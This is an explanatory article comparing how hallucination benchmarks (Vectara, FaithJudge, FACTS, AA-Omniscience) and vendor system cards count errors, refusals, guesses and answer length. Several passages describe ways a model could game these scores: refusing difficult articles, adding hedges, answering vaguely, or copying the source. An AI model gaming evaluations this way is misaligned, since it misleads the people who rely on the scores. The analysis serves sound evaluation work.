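GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro each hallucinated in 14 of 150 summaries, but GLM-4-9B hallucinated in 71 business descriptions and Gemini in six. Phi-4-mini, an even smaller model from Microsoft, matched GPT-4o on answers but did far worse on descriptions. A company that compared these models only on summaries or answers could therefore choose one that hallucinates much more often in descriptions.

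Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the 12 models, it is 0.67 between answers and summaries, 0.33 between answers and descriptions, and 0.14 between summaries and descriptions. Chance lowers these figures somewhat, because many of the models' scores differ by only a few outputs. The complete leaderboard has 46 models, including several tiny ones that do badly at everything, so its rankings would agree better.

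Judge errors probably don't explain the differences between tasks, since FaithJudge's balanced accuracy was about 85% on all three. The way sources were selected probably makes the tasks look more alike than they are. Tamber and colleagues kept only sources on which at least one of the six older models in RAGTruth had hallucinated. They wanted up to 150 sources per task but had only 139 for question answering, which suggests that this rule removed many easy questions.

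The overall FaithJudge rate pools all the outputs, so it also depends on how many come from each task. GPT-4o's overall rate is 15.9% and Phi-4-mini's is 38.4%. If there were more questions and fewer business descriptions, the two rates would be much closer, without any change in either model.

### Documents, memory and search

The FACTS benchmarks extend the comparison to tasks that don't supply a document. The Parametric part has 2,104 closed-book questions, such as who played the harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Google kept a question only if five open models had all failed to answer it and people could confirm the answer on Wikipedia. The Search part has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. All models had the same search engine and used it three to five times per question on average.

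These are the shares of responses that passed in December 2025, with each model's rank among all 15 in brackets:

| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% (1) | 63.2% (2) | 63.9% (13) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% (2) | 30.7% (9) | 60.0% (15) |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% (3) | 55.8% (5) | 77.7% (2) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% (4) | 76.4% (1) | 83.8% (1) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% (5) | 30.6% (10) | 73.2% (6) |
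| Grok 4 | 54.7% (10) | 58.6% (3) | 75.3% (3) |
| o3 | 36.2% (14) | 57.1% (4) | 74.8% (4) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed almost twice as often as o3 when given a document, but o3 passed almost twice as often as Gemini when both answered from memory. Abstention doesn't explain o3's lead on the questions answered from memory, because Gemini declined only 5.1% of those questions and o3 declined 1.9%.

To calculate the rank correlation between Grounding and Parametric, one takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, squares the differences and adds them up. The sum is 402. With n models, the correlation is

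1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

which for 15 models is 1 − 2,412 / 3,360, or 0.28. The same calculation for every pair of columns, including the part with questions about images, gives these results:

| | Parametric | Search | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Parametric | | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Search | | | −0.10 |

A model's rank on documents is therefore a poor guide to its rank on closed-book questions. But fifteen models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval around 0.28 would run from about −0.3 to 0.7.

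The correlation of 0.04 between Grounding and Search also depends partly on how Google chose the Search questions. It removed those that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Other models may still know some of the remaining answers from memory, which helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash came last. Without that model, the correlation rises to 0.27.

A new version of a model can improve at one task and get worse at another. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search and 35% fewer on Parametric. But the share of failed responses on Grounding rose from 25.8% to 31.0%, an increase of a fifth. The leading model also differed by task in March 2026, when The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported that GPT-5.2 was first on Grounding with 76.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first on Search with 85.6% and on Parametric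 with 78.9%.

Hallucination rates depend on the questions even when the type of task stays the same. OpenAI published average rates for seven of its models, including GPT-4o, o3 and several versions of GPT-5, on three sets of requests for long answers. Without web access, the rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on LongFact-Concepts, which asks about general concepts, and from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore, which asks for biographies. A biography contains many dates, places and job titles that a model may never have learned. With web access, the five models OpenAI tested this way had FActScore rates between 1.0% and 5.7%. Anyone quoting an OpenAI rate therefore needs to name the question set and say whether the model could search the web.

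### Why reasoning models did worse on Vectara's new articles

Many reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did surprisingly badly on Vectara's new leaderboard. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most capable models available in November 2025, had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, about four times that of the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

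There are several possible explanations. Reasoning models may really make more errors when they summarize. They may draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids but a reader might not mind. They may write longer summaries, with more claims that could be wrong. Or HHEM may wrongly flag more of their summaries. Reasoning itself may also have little to do with it, because these models differ from Flash-Lite in many other ways.

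One way to test the last possibility is to compare the same model, or two closely related ones, with less and more reasoning. Vectara's older data allow this for short texts:

| Model | HHEM, short passages: less → more reasoning | FaithJudge, all tasks: less → more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal, high) | 4.9% → 1.4% | |
| o4-mini (low, high) | 6.8% → 5.1% | 28.0% → 29.9% |
| o3 (low, high) | | 20.5% → 18.6% |
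| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (off, on) | 4.4% → 4.5% | 16.0% → 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (off, on) | | 18.6% → 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 (off, on) | | 19.6% → 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% → 14.3% | |
| Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ-32B* | 3.0% → 16.1% | 19.2% → 24.7% |

\* The HHEM figure is for the preview version of QwQ-32B.

In the first six rows, where only a setting changes, more reasoning made little difference or lowered the rate. The large increases are in the last two rows, which compare an ordinary model with a reasoning model that its developer trained separately. This suggests that the training of some reasoning models causes more unsupported content than the reasoning steps do. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3, which isn't a reasoning model, fits this explanation. Its rate on the short passages was 8.0%, about twice that of the original V3 and slightly above the 7.7% of the updated R1.

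These comparisons can't establish what happened on the new articles, which are much longer. GPT-5 at high effort was among the better models on short passages, but reasoning may have different effects when a model has to condense thousands of words.

Of DeepSeek's two original models, R1 had a higher hallucination rate than V3 even though its summaries were shorter (77 words on average, against 88), so length doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5's summaries were longer at high effort (96 words, against 84) but had fewer hallucinations. Length probably accounts for part of QwQ-32B-Preview's high rate, however, because its summaries were about three times as long as those of Qwen2.5-32B.

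Length is also unlikely to explain all of Gemini 3 Pro's result. If its claims were as reliable as Flash-Lite's, it would need about 4.4 times as many per summary to reach 13.6% rather than Flash-Lite's 3.3%. On the short passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash-Lite wrote summaries of nearly equal length, 73 and 78 words. A 4.4-fold difference on the new articles is possible, but it would be a big change.

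Results from other judges are the best check on errors by HHEM. In three tests with different judges, o3 did worse than GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without reasoning:

| Test | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM, short passages | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| FaithJudge, all tasks | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| FACTS Grounding, failed responses | 54.4% | 63.8% |

HHEM's mistakes alone are therefore very unlikely to explain o3's high rate. Gemini 3 Pro's case is less clear. On FACTS Grounding, it scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro but level with Gemini 2.5 Flash, far from the bottom. Either Gemini 3 Pro does particularly badly on long summaries, or HHEM flags it more often than other judges would. For example, HHEM might flag summaries that reword the article heavily more often than those that copy its phrases. Someone could test this by giving a sample of both models' summaries to a second judge and to human readers.

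The hardest explanation to test is that the model draws more inferences. A model that reasons about why de Groot slashed the ribbon in the Sydney Harbour Bridge passage might write that he was protesting against the Premier. This is a sensible guess, but the passage gives no motive, so the sentence breaks Vectara's rule. HHEM's single score doesn't distinguish such a guess from a wrong date. FaithBench's labels would, but outsiders can't apply them to Vectara's articles because the articles are private.

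A ranking from the University of Hong Kong offers a small hint. HKU's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models Hallucination Control* (2025) scores models separately for factual and faithful answers, with higher scores for fewer hallucinations:

| Model | Factual: without → with thinking | Faithful: without → with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 64 → 73 | 96 → 92 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 57 → 60 | 88 → 84 |
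| Qwen 3 | 51 → 55 | 76 → 76 |

Thinking raised all three factual scores and none of the faithful ones. This would fit the idea that reasoning helps a model recall facts but also makes it more likely to go beyond the source. But the evidence is thin. All the faithful scores in the ranking's top 19 are multiples of four, as they would be in a test with 25 items, so a loss of four points may be a single answer. o3 also scored 100 for faithfulness on this test, although it was next to last on FACTS Grounding. A short or easy test can miss failures that longer documents bring out.

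Some reasoning models rank near the top in the other results, so reasoning models aren't less faithful as a general rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both reasoning models, were first and third on FACTS Grounding. On FaithJudge, Gemini 2.5 Pro was second and the updated DeepSeek-R1 fourth of 46. Models from one developer also vary a lot on the same requests. GPT-5 scored 69.6% on Grounding, GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, and GPT-5.2 had reached 76.2% by March 2026. The published scores don't include how much reasoning each of these models used, so it's unclear whether that setting or some other change caused the drop and the recovery.

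## How refusals, guesses and answer length are counted

After choosing a task and a judge, a tester still has to decide how to count an answer such as "I don't know", and whether an error in a long answer counts the same as one in a short answer. These choices can change a hallucination rate several times over, even if every label stays the same.

### Three rates from the same answers

Closed-book tests show the problem most clearly, because some models often decline to answer. Answers to SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short questions, get one of three grades under rules from Wei and colleagues. An answer is correct if it contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference, even with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but I think". It is "not attempted" if it neither contains the reference answer nor contradicts it, which includes abstentions.

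FACTS Parametric, Google's closed-book test, uses nearly the same grades. Cheng and colleagues added a fourth, "unknown", for cases where the grader can't tell whether the answer matches the reference. They publish the shares of correct and not-attempted answers, so the remainder consists of wrong answers and any unknown ones. From these figures one can calculate three hallucination rates:

- **Wrong over all questions** is how often someone who asks a question gets a false answer.
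- **Wrong over attempted** is how often an answer is false when the model gives one.
- **Wrong over not-correct** divides the wrong answers by the wrong answers plus the abstentions. It is how often the model answers anyway when it doesn't know.

Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of the questions correctly and abstained on 1.4%, which leaves 22.2% wrong. Its rates are 22.2 / 100, 22.2 / 98.6 and 22.2 / 23.6. Here are the results for five of the 15 models, with each model's rank among all 15 in brackets:

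| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong over all questions | Wrong over attempted | Wrong over not-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22% (2) | 23% (1) | 94% (13) |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41% (9) | 42% (5) | 96% (15) |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31% (3) | 36% (3) | 70% (5) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.3% | 45.1% | 35% (5) | 63% (11) | 43% (2) |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16% (1) | 51% (7) | 20% (1) |

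Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate is less than half of GPT-5 mini's as a share of attempted questions, but almost five times GPT-5 mini's as a share of questions not answered correctly. Both comparisons are correct, because GPT-5 mini answers far fewer questions correctly but usually declines to answer the rest, while Gemini 3 Pro almost never declines.

Wrong over not-correct is the easiest of these rates to misread because its denominator shrinks as a model answers more questions correctly. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one wrong has a rate of 100%. Replacing an abstention with a correct answer can also make the rate worse. A model with ten wrong answers and ten abstentions has a rate of 50%, but if it had answered one of the abstained questions correctly, its rate would be 10/19, or 53%.

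A model can also score better on all three rates and still be less useful. On FACTS Search, where models can look things up, Claude 4.1 Opus abstained on 26.9% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 4.4%. Claude was wrong on about 8% of all questions and Gemini on about 12%, and Claude also did better on the other two rates. But Gemini answered 83.8% of the questions correctly and Claude only 65.0%. Whether the additional correct answers are worth the extra errors depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person asking.

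### What a guess is worth

If a benchmark scores only accuracy, guessing can never lower a model's score. On a question like the one about Kalai's birthday, a random date is right about one time in 365, so a model that guesses on 1,000 such questions gets about three right and 997 wrong. It still ranks above a model that answers "I don't know" to all 1,000.

Kalai and colleagues argue that most influential benchmarks score answers this way. Developers tune their models to do well on these benchmarks, which leads the models to guess, like students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also argue that adding a few hallucination tests can't offset this, and that the mainstream benchmarks have to change.

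The table above shows the incentive to guess. o3 beat GPT-5 on accuracy by 1.3 points, but GPT-5 abstained on 13.3% of the questions. If GPT-5 had guessed on all of those and got one in ten right, it would have matched o3's accuracy, but it would also have given wrong answers to another 12% of the questions.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points. If a model's confidence is 80%, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score is −0.6 points, so the model should abstain.

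Other scoring rules also imply a threshold, though benchmarks seldom state it. SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric report an F1 score, here the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy (the share of attempted answers that are correct). This simplifies to twice the correct answers divided by the sum of all questions and attempted questions. For GPT-5 it is 111.4 / 186.7, or 59.7%. One more guess raises the expected F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. The same reasoning gives a threshold for each of the other scores:

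| Score | A guess helps if its chance of being right is above | For GPT-5 on FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Zero | 0% |
| F1 | Half the current F1 | 30% |
| Correct minus wrong | One half | 50% |
| Attempted accuracy | The current attempted accuracy | 64% |
| Wrong over not-correct | No chance is high enough | Never |

F1 therefore still encourages a lot of guessing. Attempted accuracy instead encourages models to skip too many questions, since a model could get a perfect score by answering only the one it is most sure of.

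The arithmetic showing that accuracy scoring rewards guessing is hard to dispute, but it is less certain how much of models' guessing this explains. Models that face the same benchmarks abstain at very different rates. Of two OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini abstained on 67.6% of the FACTS Parametric questions and o3 on 1.9%, so accuracy scoring evidently doesn't force a developer to build a model that guesses.

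Another objection is that no single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, accepts the argument for a penalty on factual questions but notes that attempts that might fail are often useful in other tasks, such as writing new software features. A person who can check an answer in seconds may also prefer a guess to nothing. Stating the confidence threshold openly partly addresses this objection, because a tester can run the same questions at several thresholds. But this works only for models that can estimate their own chance of being right.

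### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An agent running GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped those that were ambiguous or depended on one particular document. For example, it removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

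Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt asks for the answer alone and tells the model to say so if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8:

| Answer | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
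| 24.8 | Correct | 1 |
| 25 | Partially correct | 0 |
| 28.0 | Incorrect | −1 |
| Not certain without checking a source | Not attempted | 0 |

The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of questions and multiplied by 100. It runs from −100 to 100, and guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

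Jackson and colleagues also publish a "hallucination rate", which is wrong over not-correct, with partially correct answers included in the denominator. To convert it to wrong over all questions, multiply it by one minus the accuracy. GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 0.81 × 61%, or 49%, of the questions. These are some of the first results, with an asterisk for figures worked out from the published ones:

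| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong over all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49%* | 31%* | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39%* | About 0* |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22%* | −6* |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49%* | −10* |

Claude 4.5 Haiku got fewer than half as many questions right as GPT-5 but has a better index because it made far fewer errors. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

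Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest, so about 40% of all its responses were wrong. The 88% is its hallucination rate, which people easily misread as the share of all its answers that were false. The Decoder explained it as the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts", which would be 100% for any model.

AA-Omniscience's grading also leaves some room for hedging. One of the grader's examples asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the reference answer is Carl Ginet. A model replies that it doesn't know but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. AA-Omniscience grades this "not attempted", while SimpleQA's rule on hedged errors would probably make it incorrect. A model that adds "I don't know, but it could be" to its guesses could therefore lower its hallucination rate on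 AA-Omniscience without gaining anything on SimpleQA.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out saturated ones (those so easy that they no longer distinguish between models). This lowered most models' index, now called the net score. The hallucination rate should change less, because removing questions that a model gets right doesn't affect its wrong answers or abstentions.

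According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, these models had the three highest net scores (again with an asterisk for calculated figures):

| Model | Net score | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 54 | 11% | 59%* | 5%* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 48 | 50% | 65%* | 17%* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 46 | 69%* | 68% | 22%* |

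*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported the 50% hallucination rate for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of all, 4%. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, but this doesn't mean that most of the model's answers are wrong.

Google's models fell from 88% to 11% and 4% in less than a year. The two versions of the benchmark aren't strictly comparable, but different questions are unlikely to explain such a large drop. Developers can apparently make a model abstain much more often instead of guessing if they want to, which supports Kalai and colleagues' view that incentives matter.

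The drawback of penalizing errors is that it makes abstaining look good. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 on the original index and ranked fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues point out that no real model came close to this, and the most cautious one still attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0, and the implied threshold for answering would fall from 50% to 33%.

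Artificial Analysis has since taken a different approach in its general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. The company says accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model that always abstained would get a third of the credit available for AA-Omniscience.

Under this rule, the threshold for guessing depends on how many questions a model has already answered correctly. Suppose a model has answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 100 wrongly, and abstained on 300. One more guess helps it only if the chance of being right is above 65%. For a weaker model with 200 correct answers, 200 wrong ones and 600 abstentions, the threshold is 43%. The threshold is higher for the stronger model because its hallucination rate has a smaller denominator, so each new error raises the rate by more.

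### Refusals to summarize

Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate. This is sensible because a missing summary can't be unfaithful, but only if readers also look at the answer rate.

Vectara's leaderboard calculates a model's hallucination rate only from the articles the model summarizes. In March 2026, the rate was 4.3% for Snowflake's Arctic model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but Arctic had summarized only 62.7% of the articles. Arctic therefore produced a summary that passed the hallucination check for 60% of all articles (0.627 × 0.957), compared with 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

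The articles that a model skips may be the ones it would have handled worst. Arctic answered 100% of the old leaderboard's short passages, so it may be skipping the longer articles, where hallucinations are more common. If Arctic had summarized the articles it skipped, its overall hallucination rate would have been 6.4% if it hallucinated in 10% of them, or 10.2% if it hallucinated in 20%.

Vectara acknowledges that a model could refuse difficult articles to keep its rate down, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the articles. This excludes extreme cases like Arctic, but a model on the chart could still have left up to about 390 articles unanswered, more than the roughly 250 that the leading model got wrong.

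The original leaderboard scored only the passages that every model had summarized. This is fairer in one respect, because all models are scored on the same passages, but one model that refuses a lot shrinks the test for all of them, and adding a new model can change the rates of old ones. Readers also still need the answer rate. In August 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 ranked sixth with a hallucination rate of 1.1%, although it had summarized only 89.5% of the passages, while GPT-4o ranked 15th with 1.5% and had summarized all of them.

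Models that refuse more often aren't necessarily more careful. Vectara's *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, which introduced the leaderboard in 2023, reported that some of the models with the lowest answer rates had the highest hallucination rates. Of the 11 models, Google's PaLM-Chat summarized the smallest share of the documents (88.8%) and hallucinated in the largest share of its summaries (27.2%). Many of the refusals came from content filters rather than doubt about the facts.

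A simple improvement would be to add a third column showing the share of articles that got a summary with no hallucinations. This would combine the other two columns without treating a refusal as a falsehood.

### Vague answers in FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding has to account for a subtler way of avoiding errors, which is to answer vaguely. Suppose someone gives a model a company's financial report and asks why revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company faced challenges that quarter that affected its revenue. The report supports this, but the answer is useless because it doesn't identify the challenges.

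The judges separately check for vague answers, which they mark "ineligible" and count as failures even if the document supports every word. Vectara, by contrast, doesn't count missing summaries as failures. If it did, Arctic's failure rate would be 40% instead of 4.3%.

In the first version of the leaderboard, a response was ruled ineligible only if all three judges agreed. Jacovi and colleagues report that this check lowered scores by 1% to 5%. The overall averages in their tables fell by less, between 0.4 points for o1-preview and 2.9 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The check also moved Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental into first place, from 0.2 points behind Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.7 points ahead.

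The small effect may mean that few responses were vague, or that the judges missed most of the vague ones. The second explanation has some support. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 responses that people had labeled. Their error rates imply that 150 of these were ineligible (they don't state which class is "positive", but the figures make sense only if it is the ineligible one). With the prompts chosen for the leaderboard, the results were:

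| Judge | Ineligible responses caught (of 150) | Eligible responses wrongly flagged (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56 | 49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 16 |

Because all three judges have to agree before a response fails, the panel can't catch more than GPT-4o does alone, so at most 29 of the 150 ineligible responses (19%) would have failed the check. The same rule limits wrongly flagged responses to 16 of 300. Jacovi and colleagues chose it so that the score would mainly reflect grounding and the check would remove only the worst answers. The rule does this, but a model could still raise its score by being somewhat vague.

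FACTS Multimodal, the part of Google's benchmarks with questions about images, has a more direct test. For each question, people wrote a list of essential facts. A response passes only if it covers them and contradicts nothing, and Cheng and colleagues publish both results:

| Model | No contradiction | Covers the essential facts | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
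| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| Grok 4 | 32.0% | 57.8% | 25.7% |

A leaderboard that counted only false statements would rank GPT-5 above Gemini 2.5 Pro, but one that also counted omissions would rank Gemini higher. But the lists of facts needed to check for omissions require a lot of human work, and the automatic check for coverage had a rank correlation of only 0.64 with human judgments.

### One error in a long answer

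As with Vectara's longer articles, a longer response has more chances to fail when the whole response gets one verdict. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, the chance that a response with n claims contains at least one unsupported claim is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| Claims in the response | Responses with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 100 | 87% |

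A model that writes 40 claims would therefore have three times the hallucination rate of one that writes 10, even though each claim is just as reliable.

Real errors aren't independent, and how they cluster affects the rate by responses. Suppose 100 responses contain ten claims each, and 20 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported. The rate by claims is 2% however the errors are distributed. The rate by responses is 20% if the errors fall in 20 different responses, but only 2% if they all fall in the same two.

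Differences in summary length can change how two models compare. In Vectara's first ranking, Google's PaLM averaged 36 words per summary and hallucinated in 12.1% of its summaries, while PaLM-Chat averaged 221 words and hallucinated in 27.2%. If errors occurred independently at a constant rate per word, PaLM would have made one about every 280 words and PaLM-Chat one about every 700, so PaLM-Chat would have made fewer errors per word despite its higher published rate.

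That conclusion is probably too favorable to PaLM-Chat, whose errors came in clusters. Vectara gives the example of PaLM-Chat's summary of a one-sentence passage about Veeru Devgan, an Indian stunt choreographer and director. The summary added several sentences about his family and career, which misidentified his brother as his son and credited him with a film that someone else directed. Together, these errors count as one hallucinated summary. Short summaries can also contain hallucinations. In August 2025, Google's Flan-T5-large hallucinated in 18.3% of its summaries, though they averaged only 21 words.

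Scoring by claims removes the direct penalty for length but rewards padding. If the judge flags only the wrong year in the four-sentence Sydney Harbour Bridge summary, adding four true sentences from the passage lowers the share of flagged claims from 25% to 12.5%, although the reader still gets the wrong year.

The share of claims that are wrong can be calculated in two ways. Suppose one answer has two claims and another has 20, and each answer has one wrong claim. Pooling the claims, which gives longer answers more weight, produces an error rate of 2 / 22, or 9%. Averaging the two answers' error rates, which weights the answers equally, produces (50% + 5%) / 2, or 27.5%.

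The rate by responses is more useful to someone who needs a whole document to be right, such as a lawyer filing a brief, because a longer document is riskier for that person. For comparing how reliably two models write, it is better to use the rate by claims or to compare answers of similar length. Vectara's column for average summary length helps with that comparison, but a count of claims would help more, because two summaries with the same number of words can contain very different numbers of claims.

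Testers can also ignore minor errors. Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, in which a model gets no credit for a task if its documents contain a "material" hallucination. A trivial error in a long document therefore doesn't lose the model all credit, but the judges have to decide which errors are material as well as which claims are unsupported.

### Copying the source

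A model can get a hallucination rate of zero on a summary test by copying the source. Vectara concedes this in its FAQ, but replies that the leaderboard measures only factual consistency, that a model built to copy would do badly at everything else people want from it, and that nobody should use the rate on its own.

The current prompt limits summaries to 20% of the article's length, so a model that follows instructions can't copy the whole article, but it can still copy part of it. For the bridge passage, the limit is 12 words, and the last sentence has 11: "Police led de Groot away, and Lang cut the retied ribbon." This is a bad summary because it doesn't mention the bridge or its opening, but an accurate judge would have to pass it because it is faithful to the passage.

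Leading models are unlikely to copy so crudely. However, a model that stays close to the article's wording and leaves out whatever is hard to condense may still rank above one that explains the article better but makes occasional errors. To find out whether this is happening, a tester would have to score the same summaries for coverage as well as faithfulness.

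## Whether published rates can be compared across vendors

Developers also publish their own hallucination results, often in a system card, the report on safety and abilities that comes with a new model. Each developer chooses its own prompts, judge and counting rule, so two developers' results can differ for any of the reasons covered so far.

### What developers report

OpenAI's 2026 results come largely from tests on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, the company measured how often a new response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used the same test in September. Two publications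 from October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list it as their only hallucination test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, covers three sets of prompts: typical ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A judge model with web access looked for factual errors. OpenAI reported the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets.

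The July comparison, "slightly fewer", was between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, while the August comparison, "60%", was with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for everyday chats. Sol had also changed, since the name covers a July version, which OpenAI's coding tool Codex still used, and an August version for ChatGPT. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that Sol improved enormously in a month.

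The actual rates also can't be worked out from a 60% reduction, which could be a fall from 50% to 20% or from 1% to 0.4%. The rates are in a chart, but OpenAI warns that they don't reflect ordinary use, because it chose prompts on which models were likely to hallucinate.

Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. According to an outside summary, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for factual hallucinations separately from "input hallucinations", which presumably concern what the user supplied. Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. Both comparisons are with Anthropic's own earlier models.

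Google's figures for Gemini are easier to compare with other companies' figures because they come from the FACTS benchmarks, which also score rival models. The same is true of Vectara's figures for its language model, which it ranked on its own leaderboard.

| Report | Test | Result | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Flagged conversations, by response | Slightly fewer errors | GPT-5.5 |
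| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Three prompt sets, by claim and by response | About 60% fewer errors | GPT-5.5 Instant |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged conversations, by response | Substantially fewer errors | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Factual and input hallucinations, separately | Best on nearly every honesty measure | Earlier Claude models |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | FACTS Search, by question | 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro | All 15 models in the same results |
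| Vectara, Mockingbird-2-Echo, August 2025 | Summaries of short passages | Fifth place | All models in the same edition |

None of the OpenAI or Anthropic results in this table can be compared with another company's.

### Tests built from earlier failures

A test made of flagged conversations favors the newer model. Suppose an old model and a new one each make errors in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and both make errors in 50 of the same ones. If users flag all of the old model's errors and the tester keeps only those 100 conversations, the new model errs in 50 of them. It seems to make half as many errors, although the two models are equally reliable. Running the old model again on those conversations reduces this effect, because it won't repeat every error, but doesn't remove it.

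OpenAI acknowledges the same effect elsewhere in the Astra card. Its older models did worse on a set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), and OpenAI calls this expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Comparing Claude or Gemini with OpenAI's models on the flagged ChatGPT conversations would be unfair for the same reason, since the conversations would include the known weak points of OpenAI's models and only by accident those of the others.

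Another OpenAI method, called deployment simulation, comes closer to ordinary use. OpenAI samples past conversations from users who allow this, removes the last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. A judge model then labels the result. OpenAI does the same with the old model, so both answer the same users.

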